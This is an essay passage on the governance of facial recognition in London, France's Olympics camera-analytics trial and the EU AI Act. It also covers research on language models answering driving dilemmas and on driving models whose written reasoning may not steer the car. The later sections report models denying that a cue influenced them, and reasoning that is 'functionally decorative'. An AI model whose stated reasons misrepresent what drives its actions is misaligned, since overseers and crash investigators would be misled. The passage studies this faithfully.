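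Wanted people "could" be present on almost any busy London street, so this test might permit nearly everything that the Met's hotspot rule permits now. The Met's rule for deployments based on intelligence is stricter, because it requires information that a sought person is *likely* to be at the location. If Parliament applied that wording to every deployment, the police would have to give up most general scanning at hotspots.

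The promise of bias testing also needs more detail. Mansfield's results differed so much between thresholds of 0.56 and 0.64 that a certificate for the software alone would mean little. The law would have to tie each test to the threshold and watchlist size that a force uses, and require a new test if the force changed either.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans as an important step but asked which safeguards the government would put in the Act and which it would leave to the code (Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*). He also asked whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. In its response, Big Brother Watch called codes of practice "totally inadequate" because breaking them carries little legal accountability. It also complained that the government compares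 facial recognition with fingerprints and DNA while offering much weaker protection.

Big Brother Watch wants the expansion to stop until the safeguards exist. The government is instead paying to triple the number of vans available to forces in England and Wales, and the Met plans to have fixed cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026, as SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports. A complete halt would let some wanted people avoid arrest. The case for delaying only the fixed cameras is stronger, because the police could keep using the vans in the meantime, and Parliament would find it easier to refuse permanent cameras than to have them removed.

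## France's camera trial for the Paris Olympics: a parliament limits what cameras may detect

London's police wrote most of their own rules for matching faces. Before the 2024 Olympics, France's parliament passed a law on camera software that looks for events such as an abandoned bag, without trying to identify anyone.

Cities such as Nice and Marseille had already bought software of this kind, but the French data protection authority, CNIL, held that only a law could permit its use on public streets. CNIL's *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024) gives the example of a council that may not use its street cameras to detect fly-tipping unless a law authorises it. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 authorised a trial until 31 March 2025.

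### What the cameras could look for

Under article 10, as the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), France's constitutional court, summarised it, software could analyse video in real time at certain large events, near them and on public transport. It could flag only "predetermined events" that might present or reveal a risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. Parliament set that test but left the list itself to the government, whose decree of 28 August 2023 named eight events:

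- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd surge
- too many people in one place
- a fire starting

The law banned facial recognition, all other biometric identification and any link to other databases of personal data. The software could therefore flag a suitcase but not look for its owner. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any decision about an individual, so a trained officer or security agent had to look at the video and decide what to do.

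Each use also needed permission from the prefect, the state's local representative, who had to check that it was proportionate. The prefect could authorise it for at most a month. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld article 10 in 2023 with one reservation, that a prefect must end an authorisation immediately once the reasons for it no longer apply. In Paris, the police prefect signed the authorisation for the start of the Games on the eve of the opening ceremony but did not publish it until five days later, which made it harder to challenge in court in time.

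### The results, event by event

Four bodies took part: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. They used about 800 cameras in some 70 places. The law required an evaluation, and the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) gives these counts, from which the percentages follow:

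| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Forbidden zone | SNCF, 56 days of use | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Wrong way | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% |
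| Abandoned object | SNCF, 56 days of use | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Crowd surge | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The software did worst on falls and fires. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls after the first tests because the software confused people with any object of similar size. In Cannes, it once flagged the pavement as a fallen person. Car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset set off fire alerts.

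Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At its film festival in May 2024, the software raised alerts for outstretched arms and for someone scratching his nose, but missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying. At the Christmas market, with lower cameras and better settings, it recognised soldiers' rifles, though it still flagged bag straps and pushchairs as weapons.

The low error rates for crowds are limited evidence of accuracy, because operators chose thresholds that produced few alerts. Some counted a crowd as too dense only when it had more than ten people and over five per square metre. RATP set the speed threshold for a crowd surge so high that it received no surge alerts during the Olympics.

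The percentages also don't include misses, so a detector that flagged one abandoned bag correctly and missed 99 would have a perfect score in the table. As with the gun detector at Kenwood High School, measuring misses requires separate tests, such as leaving a bag on a platform. The committee asked for such tests, but the operators rarely did them, citing a lack of time and staff.

SNCF's claim that over 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct also conflicts with its own totals. Of those alerts, 168 were false alerts about objects, so fewer than 30 could have been false alerts about forbidden zones. If the 56 days include the Games, as they appear to, more than 200 of the false zone alerts must have come from the other events, but those events produced only 179 zone alerts in total. SNCF may have defined errors differently in the two counts.

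### Why a forbidden zone is easier than a bag or a fall

To detect intrusions, staff first draw a shape on the camera's picture, for instance around a stretch of railway track. The software outlines each person it finds and checks whether the outline overlaps the shape, which it can do from a single video frame. Staff make the difficult judgement, that nobody should be in that area, when they draw the shape.

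Many of the remaining errors come from turning a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture. When someone stands near the edge of a platform, her head and shoulders can appear to be over the track. Staff can partly correct this by redrawing the shape. Shadows, reflections and, at one outdoor venue, branches moving in the wind also caused false alerts.

Detecting an abandoned bag takes more steps. The software has to recognise an object, establish that it has stayed still for a set time, such as a minute, and conclude that nobody nearby is looking after it. That conclusion may be wrong if the owner is sitting behind the bag or standing just outside the picture. The ban on identifying people also makes detection harder, because software that cannot tell one person from another may treat a stranger who stops beside the bag as its owner.

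Base rates also affect how many alerts are false. People are rarely on railway tracks, but a station is full of stationary objects. If it contains 1,000 of them and one abandoned bag, software that wrongly flags 1% of the objects raises ten false alerts and at most one for the bag. During the Olympics, SNCF traced 94 of its 168 false object alerts to station furniture and 35 to reflections, puddles and lighting. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment.

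To detect a fall, the software has to determine how someone came to be on the ground, because a person who has collapsed may look the same as one who has chosen to lie down. Developers also need many videos of falls to train the software. The trial excluded software that keeps learning after installation, so the software in use could not improve by itself from the real scenes it analysed.

### Two alerts a minute

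At the Cannes festival, the software produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about two a minute around the clock. One municipal police officer at a time handled them. The officers dealt with 25,639, never got to the rest, and sent no one out in response to any of them. The law barred any automatic action after an alert, but it could not guarantee that officers had time to check each one. The city later raised its alert thresholds, and the officers found the system much easier to work with.

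The transport operators had a more manageable flow of alerts. RATP put its reviewers in a separate room, where they checked doubtful cases in pairs and forwarded only the alerts that seemed to need attention. They forwarded 14 of the 2,085 alerts during the Olympics. Most of the others were false alarms or correct detections of something unimportant, such as maintenance workers on the tracks.

In its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), France's human rights commission (CNCDH) had warned of the opposite problem, automation bias. People tend to follow a computer's recommendation, and the commission feared that the human agent could end up carrying out the machine's instructions rather than checking them. RATP's figures suggest that its reviewers did not simply accept the alerts. The design may have helped, because an alert named the event and the camera but did not mark the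 relevant part of the picture. SNCF liked having its staff study the scene themselves, while RATP would have preferred a marker.

The software led to very few interventions. SNCF counted seven, six of them for intrusions. In one case, someone on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord had been crawling under a locomotive. The Paris police made one intervention, at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, where the cameras watched a large area that had no permanent patrols. In Cannes, officers checking a weapon alert found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

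The Comité d'évaluation attributes the low numbers partly to the exceptional police presence during the Games. Officers were already standing where many of the cameras pointed. Although the Olympics were the official reason for the trial, this made them a poor setting for measuring how much the software adds.

Even the results for abandoned objects might justify continuing. RATP forwarded two of its 193 object alerts, so reviewers looked at 191 unimportant scenes to find two that mattered. Under the threshold rule, this reviewing is worthwhile if missing such an object is at least 96 times as bad as one needless look at a screen. That seems plausible, since SNCF sets up security cordons around some 14,000 objects a year, and finding an owner quickly can make a cordon unnecessary.

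### After March 2025

The Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, judged the trial's results too limited to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several arguments for an extension. The lower house, the Assemblée nationale, also concluded in a report that it was too early for a verdict and that an extension was justified.

Parliament had by then tried to extend the trial to March 2027 through a law on transport security. On 24 April 2025, the Conseil constitutionnel struck out that provision because it was not sufficiently connected to the original bill. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether a longer trial would violate privacy. The 2023 authorisation had already expired on 31 March.

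The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps, with a proposed end date of 31 December 2027. Any lawful use of the software in late 2026 therefore depends on the Winter Games legislation, not on the law passed for Paris. An Assemblée nationale report on the bill discusses the trial along with wider issues raised by the bill's security provisions.

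### The European ban on live identification

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach, which is to ban a technique and list exceptions. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. This means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Police may do so only when strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

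- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to locate or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must first pass its own law to allow any of this. A court or an independent authority then has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. The Met's practice of scanning hotspots for a broad list of people wanted by the courts would be hard to fit within these exceptions.

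The ban does not cover software that detects a running crowd or a person on a railway track without identifying anyone. The Act forbids some other uses, such as sorting people by biometric data to infer their race or political opinions, but it has no general ban on detecting behaviour. A member state could probably let its police use software to flag people who loiter, as long as it did not identify them and privacy and data protection rules allowed it.

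The French list rules out more than the European ban does. SNCF and RATP had joined Prevent, an EU-funded project to find the owner of an abandoned bag by clothing colour and general body shape. Its developers considered this non-biometric, but the two companies cancelled their 2024 trials because French law allowed the software to detect only the bag. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, disputes such distinctions and argues that a person's silhouette may itself be biometric data.

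### Does a list keep Parliament in control?

Supporters can point to cases in which the list restrained the police. During the Olympics, a marten damaged fibre-optic cables on three successive nights near the Château de Vincennes. Before they knew the cause, the Paris police considered using intrusion detection, which would have worked technically, but they doubted that the law allowed it. Officers identified the marten by watching the ordinary video instead. The committee found no case in which an operator had used the software for an event or place that the law did not cover.

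Parliament also required an evaluation, and *Amendement no CL201* (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, 2023) made the government publish it online. Regol later joined the evaluation committee. London's police never had to submit their cameras to an outside assessment of this kind before expanding their use.

SNCF published a web page about the trial, but only 32 people visited it during the Olympics. In a survey of 1,005 people carried out for the committee, 81% approved of software that detects dangerous situations without recognising anyone, but only about one in five said they knew exactly what the trial was.

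Opponents doubted from the beginning that the trial was a real experiment. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called it a "pseudo-experiment", and La Quadrature du Net (2023) urged members of Parliament to ban the technology, arguing that legalising it one use at a time was a dead end. It expects each accepted use to make the next one easier, eventually leading to facial recognition.

Some later events support this prediction. In September 2024, four months before the evaluation came out, the Paris police prefect told a parliamentary committee that he strongly favoured renewal. RATP staff wanted the software to detect fights and unlicensed street vendors, and SNCF staff wanted automatic searches for people in real time. However, the trial did lapse on its original date, and the government needed another vote in Parliament to renew it.

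La Quadrature's deeper objection is that someone has to decide which behaviour is abnormal, which is a value judgement even when software applies it. The eight events avoid the worst of this problem because none of them is "suspicious behaviour"; a fire, for example, is dangerous whoever starts it. But the committee reports that the software sometimes treated people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people, as abandoned objects. Nobody had programmed it to look for homeless people, but a rule about things that stay in one place is bound to affect them because they have nowhere else to go.

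The list also leaves much of the judgement to operators, because "too many people" becomes a rule only when an operator chooses a number per square metre. Germany's law on automated driving similarly leaves engineers to decide how small a risk to life a car may disregard. France's parliament could require operators to publish the numbers they choose, without having to set one for every camera itself.

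Parliament could also have decided in advance what would count as failure. The law specified what the evaluation had to cover but set no minimum performance, so weak results became an argument for more testing. A better law would require operators to stage incidents, and would remove an event from the list if the software missed too many of them or produced more alerts than staff could review. Fall detection would probably have been removed after the first tests. Abandoned-object detection might have stayed, because checking a false alert takes little effort, but SNCF and RATP would have had to find out how many bags their cameras missed.

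## Language models given driving dilemmas: leaving the choice to the system

Uber's engineers, the German parliament and London's police made their ethical choices before any particular pedestrian or passer-by appeared. The system could instead assess each situation as it arises. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the obvious candidates because they can answer questions about dilemmas no programmer anticipated. Researchers have been giving them the Moral Machine's scenarios since 2023, and developers now build related models that drive cars.

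### The Moral Machine in text form

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) turned the scenarios into short descriptions of two cases, each listing who would die and who would survive. The prompt asked which case "is better for autonomous driving" and told the model to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 received 50,000 scenarios each, and GPT-4 received 10,000 because of the cost. Most of the models gave a usable answer at least 95% of the time, but Llama 2 did so only about 80% of the time. Takemoto excluded a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never chose a case.

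He then calculated the same nine preferences that the Moral Machine's creators had calculated for people. The distance between a model and the human average is

D = √( Σ (m_k − h_k)² )

where m_k is the model's preference on factor k and h_k is the human one. A model that matched people on all nine factors would have a distance of 0.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) repeated the test on 52 models. A GPT-4 version from January 2024 came closest to people's choices, at a distance of 0.6. If that distance is spread evenly over the nine factors, the gap on each is 0.2, or about ten percentage points in how often the model spares one group rather than the other. Two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 were furthest from people's choices, at about 2.0.

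Many models showed the same preferences as people, but much more strongly. The researchers report that people save the larger group about 80% of the time, while GPT-4 does so more than 95% of the time. Others reversed human preferences. Claude 3 Opus, for example, tended to save passengers over pedestrians and people of low status over those of high status.

The distance measures how closely a model imitates visitors to the Moral Machine website, including their disagreements, so a smaller distance is not obviously better. The measure penalises GPT-4 for nearly always saving the larger group, although a car that saved the smaller group in one crash out of five would be harder to defend. It also rewards a model for copying people's bias towards the rich, which the Moral Machine's creators did not want in cars.

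Larger models imitate them better, but only slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations and found that the distance falls with model size S roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation. Models that write out intermediate steps before answering were also closer to people, especially the small ones. Size had the opposite effect in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which used 116 short moral stories unrelated to cars. Each company's larger models were further from the American public than its smaller ones.

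### The same dilemma, a different answer

A car's choices should not depend on irrelevant details, and the models do worst on this requirement. When choosing between passengers and pedestrians, early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash saved the passengers about 85% of the time. The next version that Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested saved the pedestrians about 85% of the time, though nobody had announced a new policy on whom to save. If a carmaker had relied on this model, a software update could have shifted the danger from pedestrians to its customers.

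The language of the question matters too. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested models on 460 scenarios in 107 languages, using Google Translate to translate the English originals. They presented the two options in both orders. To stop models from refusing, they began each answer with words to the effect that the car should save, and had the model finish it. Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to people overall, put more value on animals' lives in Georgian and Filipino than in German or English. Machine translation may explain part of this difference, though the team checked translations in 44 languages. They found no general pattern of worse answers in less widely spoken languages.

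They also reworded the questions for two versions of Llama 3 in five ways that should not have affected the answer. In 76% of cases, at least four of the five wordings produced the same choice of who would die. In the other 24%, no more than three wordings agreed.

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups to save from death, with one to ten people in each. They then deliberately added an irrelevant cue in favour of one group, usually a single sentence such as "I personally would prefer to save" the young, and afterwards the same cue in favour of the other. The cues shifted the choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about one point when the researchers simply repeated the question. Of the statistically significant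 shifts, 18% went against the cue. With reasoning switched on, the models were influenced less by the user's wishes and more by examples of earlier choices.

The test did not involve cars, but some driving models also accept text, such as a passenger's instructions. A passenger who says she is late and wants the car to be bold gives the model much the same kind of cue.

Cars also encounter dilemmas through camera images rather than written descriptions. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same dilemmas as text and as computer-drawn scenes to six models that accept both. Given text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to sacrifice some people for others about 10% of the time when this would kill ten for each one saved, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten for each one killed. Given pictures, it did so 30 to 35%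 of the time regardless of the ratio. Another model, LLaVA, almost never acted when given text but almost always did when given pictures. The pictures also contained the written dilemma, and tests confirmed that the models could read it, so an inability to read the text does not explain the change. A larger version of the Qwen model was more consistent than a smaller one, which gives some hope that the problem will shrink. Until it does, a good score on written dilemmas is weak evidence about a system that works from camera images.

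Companies have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and the replacements may well give steadier answers. A developer could also train a model towards a chosen set of values, as *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does before testing the model on Moral Machine dilemmas. But then the developer has chosen the values, and the system no longer decides for itself in the way that made it attractive.

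### Driving choices that nobody wrote down

Cars do not currently use chatbots to decide whom to hit. Driving software that learns its behaviour from examples is a more important development, because it makes ethical choices on every trip and no engineer wrote those choices into the code.

The basic method is imitation. The model sees a situation s from a recorded drive and assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a that the human driver might take. Training reduces the loss

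L = −Σ log π(a | s)

summed over the actions people actually took, so the model gives more and more probability to what human drivers do. Suppose that 70% of drivers in the recordings leave a cyclist 1.5 metres and 30% leave her 0.9. The loss is lowest when the model gives the close pass a probability of 30%. If the car picks actions at random according to these probabilities, three in ten of its passes will be close, and if it always takes the likeliest action, none will. No formula contains a weight for the cyclist's safety. It depends on whose driving the developers recorded, what they deleted and how the car picks from the result.

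The chip company NVIDIA gives an unusually detailed description of these steps in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The system is a vision-language-action model, a type that takes in camera images and text and produces a planned movement. It receives images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of its decision, and then plans about the next six seconds of driving.

To train its driving model to give reasons for its decisions, NVIDIA needed explanations of decisions that human drivers had already made. Annotators watched the two seconds before a driver reacted to something and listed what might have mattered, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light or the rules about school buses. Then they watched the next six seconds, named the driver's decision and wrote a sentence linking it to the items on the list. They discarded clips of illegal or unsafe driving. People checked roughly a tenth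 of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

The reasons are reconstructions, since neither the annotators nor GPT-5 knew what the driver was thinking. The annotation scheme also contains ethical judgements. For example, one category covers moments when pedestrians seem to want to cross but the car continues because it has right of way or they are letting it pass. The model learns from these clips when it does not have to stop for a person waiting at the kerb.

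NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A response scores higher when another AI model judges its explanation to be good, when the explanation matches the path, and when the path is good. In simulation, the finished model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users than a version that only planned paths. Someone still has to decide how much a near miss should lower the score compared with a slow trip.

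Learned driving software is already on public roads. Since version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla's supervised system has relied for city driving on a neural network trained on video clips. Waymo says its robotaxis also use learned models, with separate software that checks the paths they propose. NVIDIA has driven a car on city streets with Alpamayo-R1, but this was a developer's road test, which involves far fewer trips and far closer supervision than a product on sale.

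### Does the written reasoning steer the car?

In 2023, Takemoto noticed that the reasons a model gave could be false. When he asked PaLM 2 why it had saved the smaller of two groups, it often answered that fewer people would die. Blandfort and colleagues later asked models about the cues, and in 78% of the cases where a cue had backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

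The test for a car is to change the model's written reasoning and see whether the car's path changes. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three models in a simulator at Uber's self-driving research group. They replaced each model's text with their own and kept everything else the same. As a check, they also put back the model's original text, which changed nothing.

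The table gives the average change in how far ahead the car planned to travel, over three seconds for ORION, a research model, and over two seconds for Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1:

| Model | Replacement text | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Its own text from a moment when it braked | −0.44 m |
| ORION | The same words in random order | −0.43 m |
| ORION | The word "depicts" over and over | −0.85 m |
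| Alpamayo 1.5 | A reason to brake for a pedestrian | −0.35 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | A reason to brake for a car | −0.39 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | A reason to accelerate | +0.08 m |

ORION's text affects the car, but the meaning of that text does not. With Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning does affect the car, and the effect builds up over time. After 5.9 seconds of text describing another car that wasn't there, the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have.

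Anyone who only compared the text with the driving would have wrongly trusted ORION over Alpamayo 1.5. ORION's stated intention matched its movement 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the situation, while Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes fell below 50%, partly because its text kept calling for braking after the car had almost stopped. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks during the drive whether Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning fits its path. Such a monitor could catch a car that speeds up when its text reads "yield", but ORION would usually pass the check.

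*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about the two driving models it tested, calling their reasoning "functionally decorative". Removing the reasoning barely changed the path as long as the model still had the camera images and the car's recent motion. The results may differ partly because Nguyen and colleagues had to use a simulator whose images were unfamiliar to the Alpamayo models. This probably made the models rely more on the text, so the text's true effects may be smaller than those measured. Training also matters, since the text had three to five times less influence on Alpamayo-R1 than on its successor, which NVIDIA had trained further to act on what it writes.

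A strong link between the model's text and its driving can also be dangerous, because a false sentence can hold up the car or perhaps send it forward when it should wait. On one simulated suburban street, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist and got stuck on all four attempts. When the researchers replaced its text with a reason to accelerate, it finished the route every time. If the text has no effect on the driving, false sentences do no harm on the road, but they may mislead an investigator who reads them after a crash. The NTSB could reconstruct Uber's mistakes in Tempe because the car had acted on the same labels and predictions that it recorded.

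### Fast enough to act on?

A language model takes time to write out its reasoning because it produces text one piece at a time. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (Dinh, 2026) identifies this written reasoning as the main cause of delay in models like Alpamayo.

NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds per decision for Alpamayo-R1 in its road tests. *FlashDrive* (2026) measured 717 milliseconds for its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, on a single powerful graphics processor, and cut this to 151. The figures come from different models and set-ups, so they aren't directly comparable. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 10 metres in 717 milliseconds, 2.1 metres in 151 and 1.4 metres in 99. Even the slowest figure is shorter than the second or more that many human drivers need to react to a surprise. But a planner that decides only 1.4 times a second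 has few chances to correct itself when a child changes direction.

Some of the remedies keep the reasoning readable. *FlashDrive* mostly avoids repeated work, such as reprocessing overlapping video frames. Dinh uses a fast component to write the routine parts and the full model only for anything unexpected, which makes the reasoning step about four times faster.

Others save time by making driving decisions depend less on written reasoning. *TacitVLA* (2026) trains a model to reason in text, but its actions never wait for the current text or depend on it. The model performs better than one trained without reasoning and as well as one that reasons before acting, with up to 3.4 times less delay than the latter. Learning to explain seems to improve driving even when the explanation doesn't affect the decision. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025)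 replaces the text with an internal code for possible actions and their results, and reports faster decisions and better driving than with text. Developers who want speed therefore have a reason to give up the readable explanations that regulators would want.

### Asking a model whether a scene looks suspicious

Surveillance software could also leave the choice to a model. The French trial limited detection to eight kinds of event, and the detector at Kenwood High School looked for guns. An operator can instead ask a vision-language model an open question about a video, such as whether anything suspicious is happening, and nobody has to define "suspicious".

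Shomik Jain, Dana Calacci and Ashia Wilson tested GPT-4, Gemini and Claude in 2024 on videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras. They asked the models whether a crime was taking place and whether to call the police. The models almost always said there was no crime or gave an unclear answer, although 39% of the videos showed one. Yet they recommended calling the police for 20 to 45% of the videos. Some models were less likely to do so in mostly white neighbourhoods, even though the researchers had not told them where the videos came from. The skin tone of the people in the videos made no significant difference, so checking only for differences by skin tone would have missed the disparity.

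Later work reports the same tendency not to recognise crime. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls this a "normality bias" and tries to correct it by having one model prompt another to look for anything abnormal in the video. This in effect lowers the alert threshold through the wording of a prompt, which risks more false alerts. An operator can at least record and test a numerical threshold. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that biased training data may influence which behaviour counts as normal.

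La Quadrature du Net's objection applies much more strongly here than to the French trial. People still decide what is abnormal, but their decisions are now spread across the training data, where neither Parliament nor the operator can read them. A police force using such a model could ask it only about listed events, but would then lose most of what the model adds.

### Should a machine weigh moral reasons?

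Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made the best-known case for moral machines in *Moral Machines* (2009). They argue that as machines work in more open settings with less supervision, designers cannot foresee every situation, so the machines will need some ability of their own to recognise what matters morally. Designers might miss, for example, the case of a truck bearing down on a car that is waiting for a school bus. Wallach and Allen have in mind something between a machine whose values lie entirely in its design and a human moral agent.

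The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (2007) built small explicit ethical agents, in Moor's sense. A programmer scores each possible action by how far it fulfils or violates certain duties, such as avoiding harm and respecting a person's choices. Ethicists supply the right answers for cases they agree on, and a learning program finds a general principle that fits them. From cases in which patients refused treatment, the program derived the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and would lead to either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The machine can then apply the principle to new cases and give it as the reason for its choice.

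Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) reject this programme in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They argue that its supporters confuse moral reasoning with safety. An automatic brake can prevent harm to a child without any concept of harm, and most of what people want from a car likewise requires no moral reasoning. If a machine is too unpredictable to be kept safe, its designers should restrict where it works rather than add moral reasoning, which would make it even less predictable. They want artificial moral agents kept off the market until someone gives a good reason for building them.

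Leaving the choice to the system may also mean that the people it injures have nobody to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns its own rules, its makers can no longer predict what it will do, so blaming them seems unfair and blaming the machine is pointless.

The Andersons and six others replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They disagreed about which reasons for building such machines are good, but all thought the research worthwhile. A supporter can also answer that asking for "safe" machines leaves open whom they should protect. The German shuttle must endanger either three people or one, and better brakes would not change that. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this and still insist that people should make the choice in advance. That argument is persuasive for any dilemma people can describe beforehand.

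A legislature can address the worry about responsibility by making the company liable for any harm its cars cause, whether or not anyone could have predicted it, as owners are often liable for their animals. This would compensate the victims and give the company a strong reason to test. But some victims' families will also want someone to explain why the car chose as it did, and liability wouldn't provide anyone who could.

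Predictability is harder to defend, because the Andersons' machines and language models have opposite weaknesses. An engineer can read the Andersons' principle and work out what the machine will do, but the principle covers only the duties and features that someone has listed, so the machine cannot deal with a situation whose most important feature is missing from the list. A language model can respond to almost anything, but its answer may change with the phrasing, the language or the latest update. The need to handle unforeseen situations is therefore an argument for language models, but the best defence against the charge of unpredictability applies only to the Andersons' machines.

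A developer could combine a learned model with fixed constraints, so that the model recognises an unusual scene and proposes a response while the constraints rule out some proposals. That would help when the model detects a truck approaching from behind and suggests pulling to the side. When every option violates a constraint, the car would still have to follow either the model's choice or a ranking someone wrote beforehand.
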